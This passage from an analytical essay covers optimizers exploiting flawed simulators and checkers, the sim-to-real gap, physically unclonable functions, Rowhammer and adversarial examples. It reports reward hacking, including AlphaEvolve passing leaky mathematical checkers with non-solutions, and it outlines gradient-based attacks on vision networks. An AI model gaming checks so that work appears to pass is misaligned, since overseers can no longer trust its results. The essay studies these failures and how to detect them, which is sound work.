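Collisions can also create energy. Many simulators check for overlapping bodies only at the end of each step, then push them apart. A 1 kg body falling at 1 metre per second can sink up to 1 cm into the ground during a 0.01-second step. If the simulator treats the ground as a spring of 10,000 newtons per metre, a 1 cm overlap stores 0.5 joules, which equals the body's kinetic energy, even though the body has not slowed down. With a 0.001-second step, the overlap is at most 1 mm and the added energy at most 0.005 joules.

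In some simulators, the design being tested can affect the length of the time step. Lehman and colleagues describe soft robots that Cheney and colleagues evolved in a simulator that saved computation by using longer steps for creatures with fewer cells. Evolution produced creatures with only a few cells. The longer steps let their lowest cells sink into the ground, and when the simulator pushed the cells back out, the creatures vibrated quickly across the floor. Cheney's team fixed this by adding damping at the ground, raising the minimum size and changing how the simulator chose its time step.

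The free energy in both examples disappears as the step shrinks. An experimenter can therefore easily test for this type of artifact by rerunning the finished design with a step ten times shorter and checking whether its advantage remains.

### Wrong rules, and real effects behind strange behaviour

Shorter time steps won't expose an exploit that relies on a wrong rule. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained simulated agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek with movable boxes and ramps. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a controller so that rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. Hiders earned a point when all of them were out of sight and lost one when a seeker saw any of them. Seekers received the opposite reward.

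The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to climb in using ramps. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area. After 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to take a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. This "surfing" was possible because the movement action applied a force to an agent whether or not it was touching the ground, and a box moved along with any agent gripping it. A person couldn't move a real box this way, because they would have nothing outside the box to push against. The simulator would have allowed surfing at any step size, and it worked dependably enough that the hiders learned to lock every box first.

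Other artifacts come from the limits of a scoring formula or of the computer's number format. Lehman and colleagues report that Feldt evolved a controller to brake aircraft gently as they landed on a carrier. Some solutions applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and earned a perfect score for gentleness. In another project, a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms put all the atoms at one point, because the physicists' energy formula did not rule this out. When they corrected the formula, the search found a different impossible arrangement.

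Some equally strange behaviour relies on real physics. Sims's first walking creatures were tall and rigid, and scored well on speed by falling over. They exploited the score, but a real tower would fall over too. In another case from the same collection, a simulator bug disabled the main motor of a robot arm. The evolved controller turned the elbow slowly one way and whipped it back, and inertia turned the whole robot towards its target. A physical arm might also turn like this, though perhaps not as far, because the result depends on friction, which may have been simulated inaccurately.

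Whether an exploit counts as model-only also depends on what the program is for. A search at the University of Freiburg found a bug in the Atari game Q*bert, and exploiting it raised the record for computer players from around 24,000 points to nearly a million. These points are real because the game isn't a model of anything else, and the exploit should work on any copy with the same bug. Exploiting the same kind of bug in a flight simulator for training pilots would not help anyone fly a real plane.

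### How well did simulated robot controllers transfer?

The reality gap is the difference between a controller's behaviour in simulation and its behaviour on a real robot. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, tested how this gap depends on the amount of random noise in the simulator. They used a Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across, and fitted the simulator to measurements of its motors and its infrared and light sensors. They evolved small neural networks for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and approaching a lamp.

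For each task they ran five searches with no simulated noise, five with as much noise as they had measured on the robot, and five with twice that much. The 30 resulting networks then controlled the real robot. The researchers gave each network marks out of 10 for the quality of its behaviour in simulation and for how closely the real behaviour matched it. These are the averages:

| Simulated noise | Obstacles: quality | Obstacles: match | Lamp: quality | Lamp: match |
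|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Across both tasks, the match averages 7.9 with realistic noise, 5.9 with none and 6.1 with double. The gaps of about two points have a standard error of roughly 0.7, so they are unlikely to be due to chance alone. However, the marks were subjective, and the experiment's designers gave them.

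The failures are more informative than the averages. One network, evolved without noise, turned exactly 90 degrees each time and circled the simulated arena indefinitely. Real turns are never exact, and their errors add up. If each turn were off by a random 2 degrees or so, the robot would typically be 10 degrees off course after 25 turns. The real robot drifted off its circuit and hit things because the network could not detect obstacles on one side.

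Another network, evolved with double noise, relied on the extra noise. It used one light sensor on each side, each driving the opposite wheel. When the simulated robot faced the lamp directly, both readings were slightly below the threshold for driving the wheels, but the noise regularly pushed both over it at once and the robot moved forward. Jakobi and colleagues found the network useless on the real robot, where there was less noise. It mostly jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the rear wall.

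Neither exploit is purely an artifact of the simulator, because real robots have noise and can turn roughly 90 degrees. The simulator included both effects, but in the wrong amounts. An engineer who understood the lamp-seeker could probably make it work by adding random numbers to the sensor readings in software. A compass might keep the other robot on its circuit. But no software on a real robot could supply the free energy that the swimmers used.

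More evolution can also close this sort of gap. Jakobi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Nolfi, Miglino and Parisi evolved controllers for the same type of robot in a different simulation. The controllers transferred badly, but they worked after a few more generations on the real robot. This quick recovery resembles that of Thompson's population after he moved it across the chip, and it suggests that the simulated solutions were close to ones that work in reality.

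### Learning where the simulator is wrong

A researcher can leave the simulator's errors in place and steer the search away from them. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2010) suggested that the best solutions in simulation often rely on poorly simulated effects, particularly in fast, dynamic movement. They therefore added transferability as a second objective alongside the usual fitness in simulation. Transferability was based on the estimated difference between a controller's behaviour in simulation and on the robot.

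For example, a bounding gait might cover 2 metres in simulation but only 0.5 metres on the robot, while a slow walk covers 1.2 metres in simulation and 1.1 metres on the robot. A search that scores only simulated distance will keep the bounding gait. With two objectives, neither gait beats the other on both, so the search keeps both gaits and the researcher can choose the walk.

Testing every candidate on the robot would defeat the purpose of simulating. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) describes a program that tests a few controllers on the robot and uses the results to predict how well similar ones would transfer, based on a short description of each. Koos and colleagues needed only a few such tests on a real four-legged robot with eight joints to find effective walking controllers that transferred well.

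This method works without anyone knowing why the simulator is wrong. If the robot tests include a controller that relies on an integration error or a bad collision rule, the method will steer the search away from that flaw. Its predictions can fail when two controllers have similar descriptions but only one uses the faulty effect. The method rejects pure artifacts instead of making them work, so its success doesn't show that they had any value outside the simulator.

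### Why the best simulated score tends to be too high

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call a related problem "simulation optimization bias". They warn that an optimizer can exploit modelling errors even in a slightly faulty simulator, and that the resulting behaviour can damage the robot.

Part of this bias would arise even if the simulator's errors were pure chance. Suppose a search scores every design under a sample of simulator settings. Let J(x) be the true average score of design x over all the settings it could meet, and Ĵ(x) its average over the sample. If the sample is fair, Ĵ(x) is correct on average for any design chosen in advance. But the search chooses the design with the highest Ĵ after seeing the scores, and then:

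average of the highest Ĵ(x) ≥ highest J(x) ≥ average of J(chosen design)

The first inequality holds because the highest Ĵ can't be lower than the Ĵ of the truly best design, and that Ĵ is correct on average. The second holds because no design has a higher true score than the best design.

If a search tests ten designs that each have a true score of 0.5, and each measured score is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, there is a 1,023 in 1,024 chance that at least one will measure 0.6. The search will therefore almost certainly report 0.6 for a design whose true score is 0.5. A likely example on real hardware is the pulse oscillator evolved on a modern FPGA. Its final improvement may have come from lucky readings.

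Testing more settings shrinks this part of the bias, but not the part caused by faults that every setting shares, such as the arithmetic that rewarded the twitching swimmers. The inequality also assumes that the settings represent reality fairly. If the simulator is harsher than reality, the best score could be too low.

Muratore and colleagues estimated the bias during training and used the estimate to decide when to stop. They varied the simulator's physical parameters throughout training, a technique called domain randomization. The controllers, trained entirely in simulation, worked on two physical test systems without further training.

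### What randomized settings can't remove

Domain randomization works against exploits that depend on a particular parameter value. A controller that balances a pole only when the friction is exactly 0.30 will score badly if friction varies between 0.2 and 0.4. Varying the friction is the simulated equivalent of testing a circuit on several chips, but it is much easier because a program can change the friction instantly.

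Varying a simulator's settings can fail to expose an exploit, as the spring example shows. A programmer could vary the weight, the spring's stiffness and the time step, and Euler's method would still create energy, since 1 + h²ω² is greater than 1 for every step length h and swing rate ω. At 1.6 swings per second, steps of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 seconds multiply the energy by about 1.6, 2.7 and 7.1 in one second. A swimmer that relied on twitching would gain energy in every case. Switching between Euler's method and a more accurate one would expose the exploit, but a programmer would have to suspect the integration method before thinking to vary it.

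Hide-and-seek is a real example. Baker and colleagues randomized the walls and rooms and varied the number of agents and boxes. Box surfing still emerged, because the faulty movement rule was the same in every game. When they reduced the randomization, fewer of the six stages of strategy appeared, so varied games may have helped the agents learn to use the fault reliably.

Randomization can also remove one exploit and leave room for another. Lehman and colleagues recount how Ofria tried to remove mutants that copied themselves faster than their parents by measuring each mutant's speed in a separate test. Programs evolved that stopped copying when they received the test's fixed inputs, so Ofria randomized the inputs to match those of the normal environment. Programs then evolved that used a speed-boosting task only some of the time. Because each mutant still faced only a single short test,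 a program that used the task half the time had a 50% chance of passing as slow. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking speeds along each family line.

Some methods adjust the range of settings automatically during training, which introduces another risk. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) warns against choosing the settings that give the highest simulated score, because this can just make the task easier, for example by raising the friction until no robot slips. The review describes methods that instead choose settings by how well the trained controller performs on the real system, or by how closely the simulation matches real observations. Both use information from outside the simulator, which varying the settings cannot provide.

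### Language models and leaky checkers

Recent systems use language models to propose the variations. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve keeps a population of computer programs, uses a language model to modify the better ones and scores the results automatically. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 67 mathematical problems, including sphere packing and finding functions that satisfy an inequality. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results in most cases and improved on them in several.

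In what researchers called a "cheating phenomenon", AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the problem set-up instead of genuine solutions. Some loopholes came from unreliable answers by cheap language models used in the set-up. Others came from checkers that replaced a condition on infinitely many points with a finite version. For instance, a problem may require a function to be positive everywhere between 0 and 1, while the checker tests only 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. The function cos(20πx) passes this check because it equals 1 at all eleven points, but it is negative over half the interval.

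Such a function passes the same check every time, just as box surfing works in every game, but it doesn't solve the mathematical problem. A finer grid would catch it, but cos(40πx) passes a grid with twice as many intervals. A dependable check must use some information about the function between the grid points. If the function's slope never exceeds L in magnitude and the grid points are a distance δ apart, the function can fall at most Lδ/2 below its value at the nearest grid point. Requiring a value of at least Lδ/2 at every grid point therefore ensures that the function is never negative. For cos(20πx) the required value is about 3.1, so the checker would reject it.

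Rounding tolerances create similar loopholes. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so checkers often treat tiny differences as zero. *Verifying formulas for interventional distributions* (2026) gives a series of examples in which a wrong formula for a causal effect differs from the right one by (1/2)^(r+1). A checker with a tolerance of one millionth accepts the wrong formula once r reaches 19. A smaller tolerance only raises the value of r at which this happens. The paper's remedy is exact arithmetic on whole-number inputs.

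Some mathematical results that exploit a loophole remain partly valid once the error is corrected. If a function that must not be negative dips a billionth below zero, adding a billionth everywhere makes it valid and may barely change the bound it proves. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) uses a check that separates such results from those with nothing left after correction. AlphaEvolve modified a program that searched for a better theoretical limit on the speed of matrix multiplication. The researchers then rounded the program's solution to exact fractions and recalculated the limit, rounding every logarithm in the direction that could not overstate the result, so any improvement that remained did not depend on rounding errors.

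Even exact checks can share a mistake. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) uses two separate software packages to verify a counterexample about a machine-learning algorithm, which protects against a bug in either package. But the paper notes that both follow the same specification, so an error in the specification would pass both checks. The specification plays the same role as the movement rule in hide-and-seek.

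### Did the proposer's knowledge make a difference?

AlphaEvolve's language model knows a good deal about mathematics and programming. Georgiev and colleagues contrast its edits with random character changes, because the model can follow the logic of the parent programs and take advice from an expert. If exploits were worthless outside the test because the search was blind, the model should have produced fewer worthless ones than a blind search would. Georgiev and colleagues report no such comparison on the same checkers, so their results don't show whether it did.

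Much less informed programs have produced very similar exploits. GenProg repairs software by evolving its code. Lehman and colleagues report that when it was given a faulty sorting program to fix, it made the program return an empty list, which the tests counted as sorted. A conventional solver can do something similar without any evolution. *Automating Idealness Proofs for Binary Programs with Application to Rectangle Packing* (2026) found that Gurobi, a commercial optimizer, could use the small constraint violations it tolerates to produce a false counterexample. The risk grew as the problem's safety margin shrank, so the researchers kept the margin fairly large.

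The random code edits, the solver and the language model all produced results that passed the check but failed at the actual task. The proposer's knowledge couldn't change that, because the loophole existed only in the checker. That knowledge could affect how soon a system finds a loophole, or how many versions of a checker the exploit passes. A proposer that understood grids could choose a function that passes on several grids, much as an engineer could design a swimmer for any step length.

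Knowledge could also help a proposer recognise a loophole and avoid it, but AlphaEvolve limits this benefit because its evaluator ranks programs by score alone. If the language model writes 99 legitimate programs and one that scores higher by exploiting a flaw in the checker, the exploit is the most likely to survive and be reused in later edits.

The loophole may be found by a search program that the language model wrote, rather than by the model itself. In the mode that Georgiev and colleagues used for most of their searches, the model writes such a program, which may then try millions of candidates without calling the model again. A numerical search can come to exploit the gaps between grid points blindly, as evolution did when Sims's creatures came to twitch. An experimenter could test whether the model's knowledge matters by running random edits and language-model edits against the same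 exploitable checker, then counting how many of each one's best results pass an exact check.

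## Which couplings stay unreliable even when they are understood?

A real coupling, unlike one that exists only in a simulator, gives an engineer something to work with, but how much they can do with it depends on what is wrong with it. Suppose someone uses a coupling to detect a signal s. A simple model of one reading is:

reading = g(c) × s + d(c) + e

The gain g is how strongly the coupling transmits the signal. The offset d is a shift that doesn't depend on the signal, and e is random noise that differs from one reading to the next. Both g and d can change with the conditions c, such as the temperature or the particular chip.

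A coupling is weak if g is small, and noisy if e is often large compared with g × s. It depends on conditions if g or d changes with c, which engineers call drift when it happens over time. One coupling can have all three problems, and the remedy for one may not help with another.

The usual remedy for a weak signal is to amplify it. In Layzell's oscillator experiments, the frequency converter did not register signals below 10 millivolts. It would have missed a clean 5-millivolt signal, but a tenfold amplifier would have made the signal easy to count. But an amplifier also multiplies any noise already mixed with the signal. If the 5-millivolt signal arrived with 5 millivolts of noise, the amplifier would put out 50 millivolts of each, and the two would be no easier to tell apart. The engineer would then have to measure for longer or repeat the measurement.

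### What repetition can do

Averaging n readings reduces the typical error by a factor of √n because independent errors partly cancel. If the noise in each reading has variance σ², the noise in the sum of n independent readings has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves σ²/n, so the typical error falls from σ to σ/√n. Because of the square root, a signal half as strong needs four times as many readings, and a signal 1% as large as the noise needs 10,000 readings before the typical error is as small as the signal.

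Often the engineer only wants a yes or a no. Suppose each reading is wrong 30% of the time, independently of the others, and the engineer goes with the majority. A vote of three readings fails if exactly two are wrong or all three are, which has a probability of 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216. For n readings (an odd number) with error rate p, the general formula is:

vote error = sum, over every k greater than n/2, of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

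where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k readings out of n. With p = 0.3 it gives:

| Readings in the vote | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 3 | 21.6% |
| 5 | 16.3% |
| 9 | 9.9% |
| 21 | 2.6% |
| 51 | 0.14% |
| 101 | 0.0013% |

The first few repetitions help little, but going from 51 readings to 101 cuts the error about a hundredfold.

Voting is a wasteful way to send a long message, because it protects each bit separately. In 1948 Claude Shannon worked out how much a noisy channel can carry if the sender may use any code at all. For a channel that flips each bit with probability p, the capacity in bits per use is:

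C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

At p = 0.3 the capacity is about 0.12 bits per use, so a sender with a long enough message can make errors as rare as they like with about 8.4 uses per bit, compared with 101 for the last row of the table. A channel that is wrong 90% of the time has the same capacity as one that is wrong 10% of the time, because the receiver can invert every bit. The capacity is zero at an error rate of 50%, and at 49% each bit takes about 3,500 uses.

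Coding only helps someone who controls what goes into the coupling. The designer of a tone discriminator doesn't control the tone, so they can average over several pulses but can't encode the tone in a sturdier form.

### Why repetition fails against drift

All of these calculations assume that each reading has its own independent error. Suppose instead that a signal moves a voltage up by 1 millivolt for a one and down by 1 millivolt for a zero, with 3 millivolts of noise. The apparatus also has an offset that changes from day to day, typically by 1 millivolt, but stays fixed within a day. If both the noise and the offset follow bell curves, the average of n readings taken on one day has a typical error of:

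√(1 + 9/n) millivolts

More readings shrink the 9/n but leave the 1 alone, because the offset is the same in every reading.

| Readings averaged in one day | Wrong answers, no offset | Wrong answers, unknown daily offset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 38% |
| 100 | 0.04% | 17% |
| 10,000 | Practically none | 16% |

With a single reading, the offset hardly matters. After 100 readings it causes nearly all of the errors, and further readings are almost worthless.

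The engineer can solve the problem by taking 100 readings with no signal present and subtracting their average from the average of 100 readings with the signal. The offset cancels, and the remaining error is 3 × √(2/100), or about 0.42 millivolts, which gives a wrong answer less than 1% of the time. These 200 readings are far more reliable than 10,000 without a reference, but the engineer needs a way to remove the signal, and the offset has to stay constant across both sets of readings.

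Voting fails in the same way. If a coupling inverts every bit on 30% of days and works perfectly on the others, its long-run error rate is 30%, but a vote of any size taken within one day will still be wrong on 30% of days. Here too, the remedy is to sense the condition. The sender can start each day with one bit whose value the receiver already knows, so the receiver learns whether to invert the rest.

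### Identifying chips by their manufacturing differences

No two chips are exactly alike, even when they are made from the same design. Gassend, Clarke and colleagues (2002) wrote in *Silicon Physical Random Functions* that random variation in wire and transistor delays can reach 5% or more, similar to the spread of nearly 6% that Whitley and colleagues later measured between hand-made oscillators. Manufacturers try to reduce this variation, but Gassend and colleagues proposed using it to tell chips apart. Engineers call a circuit that does this a physically unclonable function, because not even the manufacturer can make a second chip with the same pattern of delays.

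These circuits rely on the same sort of physical detail that makes evolved circuits hard to move from one chip to another, but they are designed to produce a different output on each chip. Each chip's output should also stay the same as the chip warms up and ages. Temperature is the main obstacle to this stability, since a change of 25 degrees alters the delays appreciably.

*Physical Unclonable Functions for Device Authentication and Secret Key Generation* (Suh and Devadas, 2007) presented designs that became the standard starting point. One of them, as described in *Improving the Quality of Ring Oscillator PUFs on FPGAs* (Merli, Stumpf and Eckert, 2010), had 1,024 ring oscillators, each a loop of five inverters with a gate to switch it on. Two counters recorded how many times each oscillator in a selected pair cycled in the same period, and the circuit output a 1 or a 0 depending on which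 was faster.

Comparing the two removes most of the effect of temperature. To a first approximation, the frequency of oscillator i is:

fᵢ = f₀ × (1 + vᵢ) × h(T)

where f₀ is the design frequency, vᵢ is the manufacturing deviation and h(T) is the effect of temperature on every oscillator. In the ratio f₁/f₂, h(T) cancels and only the manufacturing deviations remain. The circuit never has to know the temperature.

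The approximation isn't perfect, because heat slows some oscillators slightly more than others. Suppose warming slows one by 5.0% and its partner by 5.3%. If they start at 200 and 204 MHz, they end at 190.0 and 193.2 MHz, and the bit stays the same. If they start at 200 and 200.4 MHz, they end at 190.0 and 189.8 MHz, and the bit flips. Suh and Devadas report a similar pattern in a patent application, *Signal Generator Based Device Security* (2007), where bits from pairs more than 2 MHz apart were "essentially error free".

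Even one of these errors makes a cryptographic key useless. Devadas (2009), in *Physical Unclonable Functions (PUFs) and Secure Processors*, gives maximum error rates of 15% to 20%, which are hard to correct. One code he lists repairs up to 15 errors in 127 measured bits, but using it requires publishing 91 bits of correction data, which leaves only 36 secret bits. At an error rate of 15%, 127 bits would contain 19 errors on average, so even this code would usually fail.

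Suh and Devadas therefore had the designer measure eight pairs in advance for each output bit and keep the pair whose frequencies were furthest apart. Merli and colleagues report that this held the error rate to 0.48% even under the worst conditions tested. Devadas describes trials on 15 FPGAs at temperatures from −20 to 120°C, with the supply voltage up to 10% above or below normal. At most 0.6% of a chip's bits changed, while the outputs of different chips differed in 46.6% of bits on average, close to the ideal of 50%. Artificially ageing the chips did not change their outputs.

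The design discards seven of every eight measured bits. It needs even more oscillators if the designer uses each one only once, which is safer because comparisons that share oscillators can reveal each other's results. For example, if A is faster than B and B is faster than C, anyone can work out that A is faster than C. With this most cautious approach, a 128-bit key takes 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 oscillators. At an error rate of 0.6%, the key still has 0.8 wrong bits on average, so the design also needs some error correction, though much less than before.

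Gassend and colleagues expected even ratios to break down if the temperature changed by about 100 degrees. They suggested treating such a chip as two or three different chips, depending on the temperature. Choosing well-separated pairs seems to have made that unnecessary over the 140-degree range that Devadas reports. In *Security and Reliability Properties of Syndrome Coding Techniques*, Yu, M'Raïhi and colleagues cite a later key generator of this general type that worked from −55 to 125°C and with voltage changes of 20%, while using less than half of its safety margin for errors.

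### Cancelling a condition without identifying it

Merli and colleagues covered more than half of an FPGA with 2,712 ring oscillators and moved the measuring logic to different places. Wherever they put it, nearby oscillators slowed down. They suspected heat from the logic but could not establish the cause. The effect resembles one in the tone circuit, where cells with no wired path to the output apparently changed the delays of their neighbours.

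The team reduced the problem anyway by comparing only neighbouring oscillators, which experience nearly the same local conditions. The share of bits that differed between circuits rose from 43.4% to 48.5%, which suggests that the output now depended more on manufacturing differences and less on the layout. Cancelling a condition can therefore take less understanding than predicting its effect, because the engineer has to find two parts that the condition affects equally but doesn't have to know what the condition is.

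Their results also show that measuring for longer helps only up to a point. When they ran each comparison for 10,240 clock cycles instead of 40, the average share of bits that changed between readings fell from 2.15% to 0.84%. Averaging independent noise over 256 times as long should cut the typical error by a factor of 16. A bit flips only if its two oscillators are closer in frequency than the error, so the share of flipped bits should have fallen by roughly the same factor, but it fell by a factor of only 2.6. The remaining flips presumably came from slower disturbances that lasted through a whole reading, although nobody deliberately changed the temperature or voltage in these tests.

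Repetition has another drawback when the output must stay secret, because an attacker can average the repeated outputs too. One way to protect a key bit is to combine it with many measured bits and publish the result. If the measured bits lean slightly towards 1, the published bits lean in a direction that depends on the key bit. Yu and colleagues give the example of a circuit that produces 51.52% ones, where repeating each key bit 33 times would, statistically, leak it completely.

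These circuits also succeed because their task is easy. They only have to determine which of two oscillators on the same chip is faster. The tone circuit had to compare a timing effect on the chip with an incoming tone, whose frequency does not change when the chip warms. Dividing one timer by an identical one would cancel the effect of temperature, but also the time scale that the task needs. The second timer would have to respond differently to heat, as gate delay does, so that the temperature could be determined from their ratio.

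### Rowhammer

Most computers use dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), which stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell. The cells sit in rows, and activity in one row should not change the data in another. *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) showed that heavy activity in one row could change bits in the rows next to it, an effect later called Rowhammer. The paper explained that as manufacturers make cells smaller, it gets harder to keep them from interacting electrically.

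Nobody designed this coupling, and it was already widespread when it was described. *RowHammer* (2016), a summary of the same experiments, reports that 110 of the 129 memory modules tested had such errors. The earliest affected module dated from 2010, and every tested module from 2012 and 2013 was vulnerable.

The underlying disturbance is small, but memory chips amplify it. A cell's charge leaks away, so the chip regularly reads every cell and rewrites it at full strength. This normally removes small errors, but if a disturbance has changed the charge enough for the chip to misread the cell, the chip writes the wrong value back at full strength.

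The effect is only partly predictable. Mutlu and Kim write in *RowHammer* that the flips occur at "consistently predictable bit locations", and Mutlu (2023) writes in *Retrospective* that the 2014 experiments showed that people could induce them predictably. However, *Variable Read Disturbance* (2025) tested 160 chips of DDR4, a common type of DRAM, and 4 chips of a faster type, and found that a row's threshold, the amount of activity needed to disturb it, changes significantly and unpredictably over time. Temperature and the stored data also affect how likely a test is to find a row's true threshold.

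*HARE* (2026) confirms that thresholds change between measurements and notes that they differ irregularly between rows. Engineers usually set a module's protection by its lowest row threshold, so they need to find that minimum. In one module, the lowest value appeared only in the 1,539th of about 2,000 measurement rounds.

Such a late minimum isn't surprising, because if all 2,000 rounds are equally likely to contain the lowest value, there is a 25% chance that it comes after the 1,500th. Averaging 2,000 independent readings would reduce the typical error in the mean to about 2% of the spread between readings, but the next reading could still set a new minimum, however many came before it. Measuring every row in a module even once takes hundreds of seconds, during which the memory can't be used normally. *Variable Read Disturbance* therefore considers safety margins and error-correcting codes,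 which don't require knowing each threshold exactly.

Rowhammer became a serious security problem without becoming uniform across rows or stable over time. The explanation lies partly in how many rows there are. A system may have millions or billions of them, and a single changed bit in the wrong place can be a breach of memory protection. If each of N rows independently has a chance q of failing, the chance that at least one fails is:

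1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

With a million rows and a one-in-a-million chance for each, the chance of at least one success is about 63%. Real rows aren't independent and their chances differ, so the figure is only an illustration. But it shows how the overall effect can be dependable even when each row is unreliable. A tone discriminator can't work this way, because its one output has to be right for every tone.

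This also limits how well the average score in the earlier split measures a coupling's usefulness. A coupling that almost never works in a given place would have a very low average, but it may be good enough for a task that needs only one success somewhere.

### What understanding cannot repair

Some problems remain even when the engineer has an accurate model and can use all of these remedies. The simplest is an absent coupling. If g is zero, neither amplifying the signal nor repeating the measurement will help. The evolved radios would have had this problem if the PCs had been switched off.

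A coupling also stays unreliable if it depends on a condition that the engineer can neither observe nor influence. In the example with the daily offset, suppose that the signal is always present, so the engineer can't take reference readings, and that no second circuit shares the offset. The answers will then be wrong about 16% of the time. A theory of where the offset comes from won't change that unless it suggests a way to sense, control or cancel the offset. The engineer might still be able to use the theory to predict the 16% error rate in advance, which could be reason enough to use something else.

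Sensing also has to be fast enough to keep up with changes in the coupling. The coupling that inverted its bits on 30% of days was easy to correct with one test bit a day. If it instead inverted each bit independently with a 30% chance, a test bit would give the receiver no information about the next bit. The inversions would then be ordinary noise, and the capacity would be 0.12 bits per use.

Precision can be as limiting as speed. In some systems small differences grow exponentially, so a better measurement extends the useful prediction only a little. Suppose an error doubles every millisecond and the prediction is useless once the error reaches 10%. An initial measurement accurate to one part in a thousand gives 6.6 milliseconds of useful prediction, since log₂(0.1/0.001) is 6.6. An instrument a thousand times more accurate extends this to 16.6 milliseconds. If the system allows it, the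 engineer may do better by measuring again and correcting the system every millisecond.

Even without exponential growth, the required precision can be demanding. If two pulse trains near 18 MHz produce a 4 kHz beat, keeping the beat within 1% means holding the difference between their frequencies to within 40 Hz, or about two parts in a million of either frequency. The arithmetic of beats is completely understood, but an engineer can only use it to calculate how stable the components have to be. Drift that changes both frequencies by the same percentage does little harm, as with the paired ring oscillators, but any drift they don't share has to stay below about two parts in a million.

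Finally, some tasks allow only one attempt, so a coupling that gives the wrong result 30% of the time because of noise has a 30% chance of failing. An engineer who understands the coupling may be able to rehearse on a copy, wait for a favourable temperature, or pick the most reliable of several sites, much as Suh and Devadas picked one pair out of eight. The engineer can also run several copies at once in a single attempt and take the majority result, if their errors are independent. But rehearsal can't predict the noise in the real attempt, because it reveals only what stays the same between the two runs.

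## Does understanding the mechanism make an exploit robust?

Much of the recorded brittleness seems to have come from blind search, although noise, missing signals and unobservable conditions can defeat even an engineer with an accurate model. An optimizer that understands the mechanism might avoid the brittleness that comes from search by calculating how a design will perform under untested conditions. In 2017, machine vision researchers used this approach to make a fragile exploit fairly robust. But in control theory, some controllers that are optimal for a detailed model fail when one number in the model is off by 0.01%.

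### Altered stop signs

An adversarial example is an input altered, often only slightly, so that a neural network misclassifies it. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) tested whether an altered stop sign would keep fooling a network as a car approached. They attacked YOLO, a network that finds and labels objects in a picture. Their methods used the network's gradient, which measures how a small change in each pixel affects the output. One method changed the image in 20 small steps, each time shifting every pixel slightly in the direction that made detection less likely.

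The team printed 100 signs on A4 paper, with and without the alterations, and photographed them from two distances. These are the results for the 20-step method:

| Distance | Unaltered signs detected | Altered signs detected | Altered rate as a share of unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 65% | 29% | 45% |
| 1.5 m | 28% | 27% | 96% |

At the longer distance, the alterations made almost no difference. A sign three times as far away covers about a ninth as many pixels, so fine patterns blur. But some coarser patterns, which the team computed against a separate traffic-sign classifier, worked better from further away. One type cut detection to 70% of the unaltered rate at 0.5 metres and to 23% at 1.5 metres. Each pattern seems to have worked best at a particular distance.

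Lu and colleagues also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely made a mistake. It mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames but recognised it as a stop sign in the rest, so a car that relied on the majority of recent frames would still have stopped.

The team had the network's exact gradients, so ignorance of the network can't explain this fragility. But they had calculated each pattern for a single view of the sign. They also acknowledged that their attack was partly directed at YOLO outputs unrelated to stop signs, so a better attack might have lasted longer even without allowing for distance. They left open whether anyone could make an example that worked in most viewing conditions. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

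### Optimizing over many views

In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) made robust examples by including changes of viewpoint in the calculation. They wanted a 3D-printed turtle that a standard image classifier would label as a rifle from any side. Their program adjusted the turtle's surface colours by repeating four steps.

1. It assembled 40 random views, each with its own rotation, camera distance, lighting, background, camera noise and error in the printed colours.
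2. It calculated how the turtle would look in each view.
3. It worked out how a small change at each point on the surface would affect the classifier's confidence in "rifle", averaged over the views.
4. It changed the colours slightly in the direction that raised this average, then replaced some of the views with new ones.

In symbols, the program looked for the surface x that maximizes:

average over views t of [log P(rifle | t(x)) − λ × visible change]

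Here t(x) is the picture that reaches the classifier, and λ sets how strongly the program avoids visible changes. For a fixed view, each pixel is a weighted sum of points on the surface plus a constant, which makes the third step easy to compute.

Athalye's team photographed the finished turtle 100 times while moving around it. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photos, some other wrong object in 16 and a turtle in 2. The team also coloured a baseball so that the classifier would label it an espresso. It did so in 59 of 100 photos and labelled the ball correctly in 10. The classifier labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time, so the surface patterns caused the errors.

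The comparison with the stop signs isn't exact, because the networks were different and a detector has to find an object as well as name it. The camera distances in the turtle's optimization also varied by a factor of only 1.2, compared with 3 in the stop-sign test. But in December 2017, three of the four stop-sign researchers answered their own question. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) reported a method that fooled YOLO and a second detector and also worked with physical objects, though it needed large alterations.

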